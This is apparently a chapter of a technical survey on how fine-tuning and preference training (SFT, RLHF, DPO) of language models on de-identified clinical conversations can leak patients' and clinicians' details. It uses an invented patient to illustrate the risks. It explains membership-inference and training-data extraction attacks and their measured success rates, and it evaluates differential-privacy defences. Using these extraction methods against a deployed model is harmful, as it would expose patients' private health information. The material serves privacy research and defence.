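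The greater danger is that an attacker could use the ferry fire to identify Ruth, then ask a model trained on the original conversations for the details missing from her de-identified message. A hospital that shares a de-identified copy should consider who can query any model trained on the original. If it also removes identifiers before training, the model can't leak a birth date unless the software missed it.

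### Scrubbing the training data

Furukawa and Oprea also ran Presidio over the conversations and trained a model on the result. They measured what Presidio removed and how useful the model was, but did not repeat the attack. Presidio found every email address and 99% of telephone numbers, so attacks on those details should do little better than guessing. It found only 62% of locations, so the other 38% could still leak.

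The tool found all the dates and times, but only 13% of the items it removed as dates and times were correctly identified. The rest included postcodes and medication quantities.

General measures of the model's writing changed only slightly, but the damage was clearer on medical requests that required personal details. The model trained on scrubbed text gave a usable answer to 64.3% of them, compared with 100% for the original model. In the others, it wrote a tag such as PERSON in place of the real information. It gave a usable answer to 84.8% of legal requests. A model trained on Dan's de-identified replies could learn to begin its messages with "Hi NAME".

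Realistic surrogates would probably avoid this problem. If the software replaces "Ruth" with "Nina" in both her message and Dan's reply, the model can learn to copy the name a patient gives. It would be less likely to memorize the false name, and a patient who later used the assistant would get a normal greeting. Consistent replacement matters here too, because the model cannot copy a name that changes between the message and the reply.

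### Phone numbers and other planted facts

Other tests have found much higher rates of leakage. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small models on emails from the energy company Enron. The training set included 2,000 emails with telephone numbers, of which 1,000 appeared once and the rest two to five times. The researchers gave each model the text before a number and allowed it one guess.

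Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once and 73.6% of those that appeared five times. Qwen-2.5-1.5B reproduced 44.8% and 94.4%. The probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91, so an attacker could discard most of the wrong numbers.

These rates are a poor estimate for clinical dialogue. The attacker had the exact text that came before each number. Researchers have used the Enron emails for years, so both models may have been trained on them before fine-tuning. Al Sahili and colleagues did not report how many numbers the models could produce before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the 33.5% came from fine-tuning. Some numbers may also have appeared in other emails from the same sender, in which case "once" is an undercount. Still, the result shows that a direct identifier that de-identification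 misses can be at risk even if it occurs only once.

A telephone number has a fixed format and only one correct form, but a model can reveal an illness in many wordings or guess it from the symptoms. Results for telephone numbers can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a model leaks about a patient's life.

Zhu and Tran (2025), in *GEP*, gave an invented name to each patient in 1,000 online medical consultations, then made two versions of the dataset to compare fixed and natural wording. In one, they inserted a sentence of the form "The disease or symptom of [name] is [symptom]". In the other, they rewrote the patient's own account in the third person, so the wording around each name varied. They trained a 347-million-parameter chatbot on each version.

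Asking the first chatbot to complete the fixed sentence revealed at most 0.22% of the symptoms. An automated search for better prompts raised this to as much as 9.07%. For the naturally worded version, the highest rate was 4.53%. With one method of generating text, however, the rate was higher for the natural sentences (4.53%) than for the fixed ones (3.27%). Many patients shared common symptoms such as abdominal pain, so some of the successes may have been guesses. Even so, developers who test their own models with only a simple question may miss leaks that a better prompt would reveal.

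Results for planted secrets also depend on the rest of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues planted codes four times each in the bank queries, hidden from the input. On their own, these codes had a median rank of roughly 1,000th out of 10,000. When the training data also contained other codes that appeared more often, the median rank rose to first. With a constant learning rate (which sets the size of each update), the model memorized codes best if they appeared late in training, but when the learning rate shrank over time, it memorized late codes worst.

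A developer who plants a few secrets in a clinical dataset and fails to extract them has therefore learned little about the risk to Ruth's privacy. Her brother's lupus may come up in several messages, in different words, and Dan may repeat it only some of the time. A more realistic test would plant invented facts in the same irregular way, in both speakers' turns, and check for any wording that reveals them.

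## What preference training adds to the risk

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a reply word for word. Preference training only has to teach the model which of two replies is better, so in principle the model could learn the judgement without learning the wording. RLHF comes fairly close to this because it turns each comparison into a score before the final model learns from it. DPO, however, trains the final model directly on both replies.

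Developers usually run either method after SFT, so the finished model may also leak text it memorized during SFT. Preference training can add leaks, preserve those from SFT or remove some of them.

### How a reward model passes on a score

RLHF begins with a reward model, which learns from preference pairs by reducing

loss = −log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

Here R(reply) is the score the reward model gives a reply to a particular message. The loss is 0.69 if Dan Osei's reply to Ruth Calloway and a generic one get equal scores, and 0.13 if Dan's reply scores two points higher. The reward model processes every word of both replies and could memorize some of them.

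The final model doesn't train on either reply. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it receives Ruth's message, writes a reply of its own and gets a score for it. Training makes that reply more likely if the score is better than usual and less likely if it is worse. In simplified form, each update moves the model's parameters in the direction

A × ∇log P(sampled reply | message)

where A is how far the score is above or below average, and ∇log P is the direction that most quickly raises the probability of the reply. To learn Dan's sentence about the antibody test this way, the model would have to write something very like it by chance, probably more than once. A single number gives too little information to lead it to a particular wording.

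Patients' messages are more exposed because the model processes them in every round. The model may repeat parts of Ruth's message in its replies, even though this stage doesn't train it to write that message. Suppose it writes, "As the only farrier on the island, you may need help with the shoeing," and the reward model scores this highly because it seems attentive. Training then makes the model more likely to output Ruth's most identifying detail, which Dan's reply left out.

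With the KL penalty, the full objective is to maximize, on average over the model's own replies,

R(reply) − β × log(P(reply) / P₀(reply))

where P₀ is the probability under the starting model. As *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) notes, this is typically the model that came out of SFT. A larger β makes it more costly to depart from that model. The best possible solution has a simple form:

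P(reply) ∝ P₀(reply) × exp(R(reply) / β)

The penalty can therefore preserve old memorized text as well as prevent new memorization. Suppose that after SFT a model can give only two replies to a message, a memorized one with 90% probability and a generic one with 10%, and that the reward model scores the generic one a point higher. If β is 0.5, the memorized reply keeps a probability of about 55%. If β is 0.1, its probability falls to about 0.04%. But if the reward model scores the memorized reply higher, a weak penalty makes that reply even more likely. This could easily happen if the reward model has learned to give clinicians' replies higher scores.

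### How DPO trains on the replies themselves

DPO starts from the same solution. Rearranging it gives the score in terms of probabilities:

R(reply) = β × log(P(reply) / P₀(reply)) + C

where C depends only on the message. Both replies in a pair answer the same message, so C cancels when this expression goes into the reward model's loss. The result is the DPO loss, −log σ(d), where d = β × [r(better) − r(worse)] and r is the log ratio in that expression. The slope of −log σ(d) is −σ(−d), and P₀ stays fixed during training, so the gradient is

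∇loss = −β × σ(−d) × [∇log P(better) − ∇log P(worse)]

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient. This raises the probability of the better reply, as SFT would, and lowers the probability of the worse one.

The factor σ(−d) scales how strongly a pair changes the model. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the model still matches its starting version, and about 0.02 once d reaches 4. Under DPO, the model therefore learns little more from a pair once it clearly separates the two replies, whereas SFT keeps raising a reply's probability until it is close to 1. The DPO loss can also fall while both replies become less likely, as long as the worse reply's probability falls faster.

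For Ruth, the effect depends on who wrote the replies.

| Better reply | Worse reply | What training tends to make more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Dan's real reply | Generic machine-written reply | Dan's wording, including the brother's lupus and the antibody test |
| Soothing machine-written version | Dan's real reply | The new wording, which may keep the same facts |
| Machine-written reply | Another machine-written reply | Whatever the better reply repeats from Ruth's message |

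In the first case, both replies mention swollen hands but only Dan's mentions lupus, so they differ mostly in details specific to Ruth. The model might learn from this to copy family illnesses from patients' messages, without retaining anything about her brother. However, the evidence for such copying comes from SFT, and DPO may have a different effect.

The comparison between replies also affects names that de-identification misses. If both replies open with exactly the same greeting, the two gradient terms for those words cancel, so the greeting contributes nothing to the update. But if Dan wrote "Hi Ruthie" and the machine-written reply has no greeting, training raises the probability of "Ruthie".

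According to *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), developers typically have a language model write both replies and ask people to choose between them. The final model then has no clinician's words to memorize from the pair, but it can still learn facts about patients. For example, *UW-BioNLP at ChemoTimelines 2025* (2025) describes a model that extracts chemotherapy details from medical notes. After five epochs of SFT, the model wrote eight answers for each training example. The researchers marked the answer with the most correct details as better and the one with the fewest as worse. DPO therefore favored the answers that contained the most information about each patient's treatment, even though the model had written them all.

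### First measurements of each route

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) were the first to compare these routes, in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They used Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to fill in missing sections of computer programs. A larger model had written the 6,554 test programs, so the experiment put no real person's data at risk.

The researchers counted a passage as memorized if the model's completion was within a normalized edit distance of 0.1 of the original and a control model that had not trained on the test programs did not come that close. They excluded very short passages and those that closely resembled text in the prompt, since a model could produce these without memorizing them.

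To imitate personal data, the researchers used the 2,992 programs in which one line opened a file. In about half, they replaced the file's location with one of 100 invented paths, some containing a person's name, and labelled the results as good. They left the other half unchanged and labelled them as bad. Each invented path appeared in about fifteen programs.

The table shows how often each route led the final model to reproduce the training text.

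| Route | Ordinary code | Paths resembling personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO with Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO with Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Identity preference optimization (IPO), like DPO, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On ordinary code, it led to about as much memorization as direct fine-tuning and about twenty times as much as the reward model.

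In one failed run, Pappu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, and the final model answered every prompt with a single "#", the character that begins a comment in Python. The ordinary code in the data all had good labels, and 40% to 50% of its lines were comments, so the reward model had probably learned to score comments highly. It had passed on a common feature of the data rather than a particular line. By analogy, a reward model trained on clinicians' replies might teach a medical assistant to ask about family history, but is unlikely to teach the assistant that Ruth's brother has lupus.

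The comparison with IPO is less reliable because the models and controls differed. Direct fine-tuning and RLHF used Gemini Nano-1, while IPO used two Gemma models. The control for IPO was the original Gemma model, which had not been trained for this task, so some of the apparent memorization may be ordinary improvement at completing code.

It is also unclear why IPO memorized so few of the invented paths, when direct fine-tuning memorized them more often than it did ordinary code. A developer considering IPO or DPO for clinical dialogue can't tell from these results whether a patient's details would be memorized more like the ordinary code or more like the paths.

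The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each reinforcement learning prompt and checked whether it produced the next 50. Even after 70 epochs with the weakest KL penalty, it reproduced fewer than 0.5% of the prompts. A tenfold increase in the learning rate nearly doubled the rate measured after 14 epochs. With the larger Gemini Pro, the rate stayed below 1% on several datasets, including one of ordinary instructions. These results are reassuring about long copied passages, but the test excluded messages as short as Ruth's, and a model could reveal her trade in five words.

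### What survives from supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning did not erase everything the model had memorized. In one experiment, Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the test programs, then ran reinforcement learning without them. Of 319 passages of ordinary code that the model had memorized, 43% to 47% were still memorized afterwards. That is slightly less than half, although the paper's abstract calls it a majority of cases.

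The strength of the KL penalty made little difference for ordinary code but a large difference for the invented paths. The fine-tuned model reproduced those paths in 54.8% of its completions. After reinforcement learning, that rate was unchanged with the strongest penalty but fell to 46.8% with a medium penalty and 12.6% with the weakest, which was a hundredth as strong as the strongest.

Weakening the penalty to protect privacy would be risky. In the other experiment, the weakest setting produced only "#", and a model that stops giving a memorized answer to one prompt may still give it to another. If a developer fine-tunes a model on Dan's replies and then runs RLHF, the fine-tuning probably determines most of the risk to Ruth.

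### Detecting preference pairs

Membership inference can detect weaker traces than these copying tests can. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMIA, an attack for preference data. It computes the ratio of a reply's probability under the trained model to its probability under a reference model, usually the SFT version. To test a whole pair, it subtracts the worse reply's ratio from the better reply's.

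They compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that developers often use in RLHF. One of their datasets contained programming questions from Stack Exchange, with answers ranked by readers' votes. The table gives the AUC for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Better answer | Worse answer | Whole pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
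| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

DPO left a clear trace of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so marking Dan's reply as the worse one would not hide it from this kind of attack. Someone who had both replies could detect their use in training much more reliably than someone who had only one. The people most likely to have both are those who labelled the data.

Feng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the difference. DPO learns from a fixed set of replies, while PPO keeps generating new ones. Both methods perform worse if the learned reward is inaccurate or the prompts are unrepresentative. DPO has another source of error because the replies in the dataset are a small sample of those the model could write. This error reduces DPO's performance more on new data than on the pairs it trained on, and a membership attack exploits that kind of gap.

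The proof compares upper limits on each method's errors, leaves out the KL penalty, and assumes that training finds the best possible solution. It gives a reason to expect a difference but doesn't show how large it will be. The same analysis suggests that smaller datasets are more exposed, which is a concern in medicine because expert judgements are expensive to collect.

Some of the measured difference may come from the training settings. The learning rate for DPO was about nine times that for PPO, and a higher rate generally leaves stronger traces of the training data. The difference also depended on the task. On film reviews, where the model had to favor positive sentiment, the AUC for whole pairs after DPO was only 0.50 to 0.56 in the three larger models with reported results. Mistral-7B learned to tell the better reply from the worse in more than 90% of cases within a fifth of an epoch.

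The DPO gradient shrinks once a model separates the two replies in a pair, which would help explain this result. If so, pairs of similar, carefully written clinical replies would leave stronger traces in the model than pairs whose worse reply is easy to recognise. Nobody has tested this on medical data.

### Adding privacy preferences

In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (August 2026) tested whether DPO could teach a model to keep personal details private. They trained two small Gemma models on 1,000 ordinary preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, plus 269, 538 or 1,076 privacy pairs. In each privacy pair, the worse reply revealed an invented identifier and the better one did not.

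An adapted version of PREMIA detected the pairs used to train the larger model without privacy pairs, which had 2 billion parameters, with an AUC of 0.80. Training lasted only 100 steps and used most pairs about once, at a learning rate one hundredth of the DPO rate in the study by Feng and colleagues. DPO can evidently leave a detectable trace without a high learning rate or many epochs, although each attack set contained only 83 to 100 training pairs and the study did not include PPO.

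Adding privacy pairs made the models less likely to produce the invented identifiers. In the larger model, the identifiers' average log probability per token fell from −7.3 without these pairs to −11.8 with the fewest and −31.9 with the most. This doesn't show that the method reduces memorization, because the models without privacy pairs had never trained on the identifiers and so couldn't have memorized them, while the others had trained specifically not to produce them.

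The drop in the membership attack's overall AUC also overstates the privacy gain. Across all pairs, the AUC fell from 0.80 to between 0.60 and 0.63, partly because the attack set now included privacy pairs, which the attack couldn't distinguish from unused ones. With the largest number of privacy pairs, the AUC was still 0.81 for both the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. With fewer privacy pairs, these ordinary pairs became somewhat harder to detect, but the samples were small and each result came from only three training runs.

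This method might discourage a medical assistant from reading out a record number, but it does little to protect Ruth if her conversation is among the ordinary pairs. Putting her real details into rejected replies would teach the model to avoid them, but it would also require a dataset that links those details to her. Invented identifiers avoid this problem, and Yang and colleagues used only those.

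### Traces of prompts and reference answers

The low AUC for PPO in PREMIA tests is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems, because those attacks test for fixed replies that PPO never trained on. A better attack would test for changes in how the model answers a prompt.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, built such an attack for models trained on mathematics problems. A program checks each answer in this kind of training, so there is no reward model. The attack generates several answers to a problem with the model before and after training, then compares how often the answers are correct and how much their probabilities have changed. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84, while most attacks based on fixed text were below 0.60. In a smaller test of the same kind of training, *From Representation to Readout* (2026)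 also found little signal for attacks based on the probability of a fixed answer.

The attack worked best on problems the model had learned to solve during training, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.94. On problems the model could solve every time before training, the attack was close to guessing. Likewise, a routine message about a cold might change a medical assistant very little, while an unusual one like Ruth's might change it more. But Liu and colleagues needed access to the model's internal probabilities and a program that could mark answers right or wrong. They note that their method does not carry over directly to the subjective preferences used in RLHF.

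A newer method, on-policy distillation, gives the model much more information than a score. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each next token. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which the teacher also has a reference answer that the student never receives. A developer could use Dan's reply as the reference, so that his judgement would influence every word of the student's training without his text appearing in the student's input.

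Lu and colleagues tested their attack on fifteen models trained on mathematics, computer code or medical exam questions. It detected training records with an average AUC of 0.875, while existing attacks averaged 0.61 even when the researchers chose the best one for each model. The attacker needs the full question and reference answer, along with several comparison models trained on similar data. These would be hard for a stranger to obtain but much easier for a former employee of the developer.

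### A test on medical conversations

*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) comes closest to testing preference training on de-identified clinical dialogue. It used MedDialog, a collection of doctor-patient conversations, after Presidio had replaced identifiers with placeholders. Each preference pair combined a doctor's real reply, treated as the better one, with a reply from a language model told to act as a non-expert. Bhujel fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the conversations, trained a reward model on the pairs, then ran PPO. The study mainly tests a form of differentially private training, but it also includes ordinary SFT and PPO models for comparison.

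PPO added no measurable leakage in Bhujel's test. Six membership attacks on the ordinary SFT model had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.55, and none of the AUCs changed by more than 0.001 after PPO. Bhujel also planted 25 invented secrets in the training data and could not extract any of them.

The attacks may have been too weak to find a problem. Bhujel deliberately overtrained another SFT model for 20 epochs, and it predicted new replies far worse than the original model did, a clear sign of overfitting. Yet the same attacks did no better on it, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.53, so their failure on the other models provides little assurance. Extracting none of the 25 planted secrets is also compatible with a true extraction rate of up to about 11%, if the secrets are independent tests.

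The training method may also have limited memorization. Bhujel used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of new ones. The study did not include DPO. The doctor's real reply was always the better one in each pair, so training with DPO on those pairs would have tested the combination most likely to reproduce clinicians' words.

### Recovering alignment data without knowing it

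Most of these tests begin with a passage or record that the attacker already has. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, instead gave each model only the formatting that introduces a user's message and let it continue. Developers generally add this formatting after pretraining, so it can lead a model to produce text like its alignment data.

Researchers looked for training data in the output of two models whose developers had published that data. They generated a million samples from OLMo 2, which had been trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and compared them with the SFT data but not with the 378,000 DPO pairs. They also generated 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had been trained on mathematics with PPO, and found that some repeated training questions word for word.

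The second result is surprising because PPO doesn't directly train a model to write the questions. But many of them became more likely after training, and the probability of some rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Barbero and colleagues could not explain why. In a medical assistant, the corresponding text would be patients' messages. An attacker might get the assistant to write one of these messages without knowing any patient's name.

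This is compatible with the finding by Pappu and colleagues that fewer than 0.5% of prompts were memorized. They tested whether a model could complete each prompt, whereas Barbero and colleagues searched a very large number of outputs for any matches. A model that reproduces 0.5% of 100,000 patient messages would expose 500 of them.

The medical risk could be lower than these examples suggest. Mathematics problems often appear in many places online, and OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce alignment examples if its earlier training data contained similar ones. Ruth's message has no public copies. The study also had no control model trained without the examples, so some matches may have come from pretraining. Comparing probabilities before and after PPO partly addresses this, but PPO may also have made the model better at writing mathematics questions in general. The attack also requires control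 over the formatting, which users of commercial chatbots usually don't have.

### When similar text reveals a person's facts

Barbero and colleagues found very little memorization when they counted matching characters. They then compared texts using an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. From this comparison, they conservatively estimated that character matching had missed at least nine-tenths of the recoverable data.

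One pair of texts shows why the measures disagree. OLMo 2 produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question from its training data, but with different numbers in four of the five answer options. The embedding score was 0.986, above the researchers' memorization threshold of 0.95, while the character-matching score was 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9. The altered question would be just as useful for training another model. Barbero and colleagues showed this by training new models on extracted data and recovering most of the original models' performance.

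Such a comparison can miss details that a patient's privacy depends on. For example, a model might write, "My hands have swollen up since the barn fire. I'm the only blacksmith in the village, and my sister's lupus began this way." This would probably score as very similar to Ruth's message, but it describes someone else. A short output such as "The island's farrier has a brother with lupus" might score lower, although it reveals more about her.

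High scores should also be compared with a baseline. The closest training example to each output had an average score of 0.892 when the researchers included the formatting that introduces a user's message, and still averaged 0.857 when they left it out. The tenfold undercount therefore refers to text similar enough to be useful for training, and it can't be applied to the number of patients a model exposes.

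Embedding scores could still help auditors choose which outputs to read, but the auditors would then need to check specific facts and rule out guesses, as Ronaghi and colleagues did with clinical notes. Those researchers compared patients inside and outside the training data, and removed from the prompts medicines that would have given away a diagnosis. Their software for separating revealing passages from template text was fairly reliable, and of 100 passages it had classed as clinically revealing, 94 were classed correctly.

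For conversations, an auditor could list the facts in Ruth's message, then search for outputs that combine several of them in any wording. An output that mentioned a farrier, an island and a brother with lupus would count as a match even if it got the ferry fire wrong, but one that mentioned only swollen hands would not.

### Which routes carry the most risk

SFT and DPO on real replies appear most likely to expose clinicians' wording, and training a reward model appears much safer. The evidence of copying is stronger for SFT and includes copying from medical conversations. Membership attacks provide stronger evidence of risk for DPO, but the closest evidence that DPO leads to copying comes from IPO on code. The risks can add up because many developers fine-tune on real replies before running DPO.

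Patients' messages need separate protection. Using machine-written replies keeps the clinician's words out of the preference pairs, but the patient's message stays in the prompt and the replies can repeat it. Models trained with reinforcement learning seem to reproduce few prompts exactly, though attacks can detect some of the training prompts and occasionally recover a whole one. Distillation from a teacher model with access to real replies should be treated as a higher risk for membership inference, even though the student model never receives those replies.

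A cautious developer could use the real conversations only to train the reward model, keep that model private, and use invented patients' messages for reinforcement learning. Ruth's and Dan's words would then affect the final model only through scores. This would work only if the developer had not already fine-tuned the model on the same conversations. The developer would also give up whatever the model would have learned from real messages, and the 0.9% result for code shows that some text may still reach the final model.

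No known study has tested whether DPO on clinical dialogue leaks what clinicians or patients said. Nor has anyone compared SFT, DPO and RLHF on the same clinical conversations with the same model and similar training settings. Bhujel tested membership inference and planted secrets after PPO, but not whether the model revealed paraphrased facts about real patients. It is also unknown whether someone who obtained a clinical reward model could recover details from it.

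## Technical protections and what each one covers

Tests for leakage show only whether particular attacks worked. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what any attack could learn about one record from a trained model, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A training procedure meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible results,

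Pr[training on D gives a result in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a result in E] + δ

Here E could be the set of models that write "lupus" when someone asks about Ruth Calloway's brother. The formula limits how much including Ruth's record in the data can raise the probability that training produces such a model. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give more privacy, and δ (delta), often 0.00001, is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

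Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Ruth's record was in the training data. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, nothing about the model can justify raising that estimate above 23%. If ε is 8, the ceiling is 99.7%.

The guarantee for a model trained with differential privacy covers anything a developer computes from the model without going back to the data, so it holds no matter how many questions people ask the model. But each further training run on the same data raises the total ε, which weakens the guarantee. Two runs at ε = 1 have a combined guarantee of ε = 2.

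### Clipping and noise

Ordinary training computes a gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the loss, and then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) is the usual private version. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, describe an update that the computer repeats many times:

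1. Pick a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Clip each gradient g by multiplying it by min(1, C / length of g), so that none is longer than a chosen limit C.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Subtract the noisy average, multiplied by the learning rate, from the parameters.

An accounting program adds up the privacy loss over all the updates and calculates how much noise will keep the total within the chosen ε and δ.

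If C is 1 and the gradient for Ruth's conversation has length 5, clipping multiplies it by 0.2. In a batch of 100, her conversation then contributes at most 0.01 to the average, and the noise makes such a small contribution hard to detect. Clipping probably affects unusual conversations most, because the model predicts them badly at first and their gradients tend to be long. This helps protect patients like Ruth, but the model also learns less about rare illnesses.

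### What counts as one record

Differential privacy protects individual records, and the developer decides what counts as a record. If each conversation is a record, a guarantee of ε = 1 applies in full only to patients with one conversation in the data. Removing a patient with 20 conversations changes 20 records. Each change can multiply the probability of a result by up to e, so together they can multiply it by up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. That patient's guarantee is therefore ε = 20, which offers no practical protection. If δ is above zero, it also grows with the number of conversations. In the portal dataset that Seegmiller and colleagues built, which has about fourteen conversations per patient, ε = 1 per conversation would become about 14 for a typical patient.

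The developer could give Ruth a guarantee of ε = 1 by training with ε = 0.05 per conversation, but this requires much more noise. Using at most three conversations from each patient would lower her total to ε = 3, but would mean discarding data.

The developer could also treat everything from one patient as a single record. Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues did this in *Learning to Diagnose Privately* (2026), merging each patient's chest X-ray reports before training small models to label abnormalities. At ε = 10, the best F1 score was 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for the same method without privacy and 0.96 when they trained all of the model's parameters without privacy. The small loss is encouraging, but the researchers class ε = 10 as weak privacy. Their models had at most 42 million parameters and chose from a fixed list of labels, which is much easier than writing a reply to a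 patient.

Even with one record per patient, the guarantee does not cover facts about Ruth that appear in other people's records. If forty islanders mention the ferry fire, the model can learn about it without her record. Her brother may have his own record, but hers also mentions his lupus, so a guarantee for a single record does not fully cover him. Dan Osei gets almost no protection for anything he says about himself because he writes to hundreds of patients.

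### Three ways to make preference training private

Private training methods differ in how much of a preference pair they protect.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* introduced PrivDPO in August 2026. PrivDPO protects only the judgement about which reply is better. In ordinary DPO, the factor σ(−d) sets how strongly a pair of replies changes the model. Swapping the labels "better" and "worse" changes this factor to σ(−d) − 1 but does not change the rest of the gradient, so PrivDPO needs to randomize only one number per pair. If the factor is 0.5 and ε is 1, PrivDPO replaces it with 1.08 in 73% of cases and −1.08 in 27%. The average is still 0.5, but an observer can no longer tell with confidence from a single update which reply the rater preferred.

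This method assumes that an attacker already knows the message and both replies, and according to the paper, it is not enough when the message or replies are sensitive. It would leave Ruth's words unprotected. The warm-up stage before PrivDPO trains the model on both replies without noise, which is a particular problem for clinical dialogue. If one of the replies is Dan's, the model learns to reproduce it as it would in ordinary SFT.

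*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) protects all of a rater's judgements together, and also treats the messages and replies as public. The simplest approach is to flip some judgements at random, but this works badly for raters who contribute many. If a rater with 50 judgements is given a total of ε = 8, each judgement gets only ε = 0.16, so the developer would keep the true answer 54% of the time and reverse it 46% of the time.

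Zhang and colleagues average the gradients from each rater's judgements, discard the averages that are far from the others, and add noise to the rest. The remaining averages are close together, so they need less noise. In medicine, however, this could discard the judgements of the one specialist who recognises a rare disease.

Cho and Sun's method covers the patient's message, both replies and the judgement. It trains only the reward model on the conversations, using DP-SGD. A public model then writes several replies to each new message, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Because the public model never trains on the conversations, the reward model's privacy guarantee extends to the whole system. It would no longer do so if the developer first fine-tuned the public model on Dan's replies without differential privacy. The guarantee also applies to one record at a time,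 so a patient with 20 records has much weaker protection.

The table shows how well each method learned the preferences. Reward accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the model ranks the reply people preferred higher, so guessing would give 50%. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's summaries over those of the SFT model that training started from.

| Method | What it protects | Result | Comparison |
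|---|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | One judgement | 63.6% reward accuracy | 64.8% without privacy |
| Zhang and colleagues, ε = 3 | One rater's judgements | 39% win rate | 50% would be a tie |
| Zhang and colleagues, ε = 8 | One rater's judgements | 63% win rate | 50% would be a tie |
| Cho and Sun, ε = 1 | One whole record | 59.4% reward accuracy | 52% for DPO with the same privacy |
| DP-SGD applied to DPO, ε = 16 | One whole record | 55% reward accuracy | 64% without privacy |

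The studies used different models and data, so only the comparisons within each row are reliable. Hiding one judgement reduces accuracy only slightly. However, at the stricter setting of ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 preferred PrivDPO's replies to those of ordinary DPO in only 40% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the model. At ε = 3, the method of Zhang and colleagues produced a worse model than skipping preference training.

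The last row comes from a test in the PrivDPO paper that used DP-SGD to protect the words while the final model trained on them directly. The model learned little, even with a very weak privacy guarantee. Training also took six times as long, partly because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every record.

Training only a reward model seems a better way to protect the words. Cho and Sun compare it with other private methods, so their results don't show how much accuracy privacy cost. Accuracy barely changed between ε = 0.5 (58.9%) and ε = 2 (59.7%), which suggests that noise was not the main limit. They had trained only a final layer on top of a fixed model. Their theory points the same way. For n pairs and d trainable parameters, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at most

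d/n + d/(n²ε²)

The second term is the one that privacy adds, and it equals the first term divided by nε². With the 32,000 pairs in Cho and Sun's experiment and ε = 0.05 per pair, the second term is about 1% of the first. A patient with 20 pairs would then have a total ε of 1. The missing constants could change the 1% figure considerably, and Cho and Sun did not test privacy for whole patients, but this would be a promising experiment.

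Choosing among finished replies has its own drawbacks. When a user asked for an executive's telephone number, the system picked an invented number if it had two or four replies to choose from, and a refusal if it had eight or more. A medical assistant built this way might have to write a dozen replies to each message, and its advice could never be better than what the public model can write.

Privacy-preference pairs, which teach a model not to reveal identifiers, provide none of these guarantees.

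### Synthetic notes

Developers can also train a private model on real records, have it write synthetic ones, and share only those. Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, tested this with 1,304 clinical notes from the i2b2 collection. They extracted up to 100 or 200 key phrases from each note, deleted any identifiers among them, and fine-tuned three models to write a note from the phrases. The table shows how many real notes had at least one identifier reappear in the matching synthetic notes, averaged over three runs with up to 100 phrases per note.

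| Privacy setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 27 | 13 | 15 |
| ε = 4 | 32 | 16 | 20 |
| ε = 8 | 30 | 19 | 28 |
| No differential privacy | 29 | 25 | 49 |

Differential privacy reduced leakage substantially in GPT-2 but made almost no difference in Llama-3.1, the newest of the three models. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what the method protects and what they counted. The method limits the influence of any single note, but a hospital's name or a common date may occur in hundreds of notes. Some matches may also be correct by chance, since the count included ages and dates.

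The key phrases are a further weakness because they came from the real notes without any noise, so the model's privacy guarantee doesn't extend to the synthetic notes. If the phrases for Ruth's record included "farrier" and "ferry fire", the synthetic version would probably mention both, however small ε was during training. Following a real record this closely may make a synthetic one useful, but it also makes it risky. Broad prompts such as "a woman with swollen hands" would be safer but would give the developer less control over the content.

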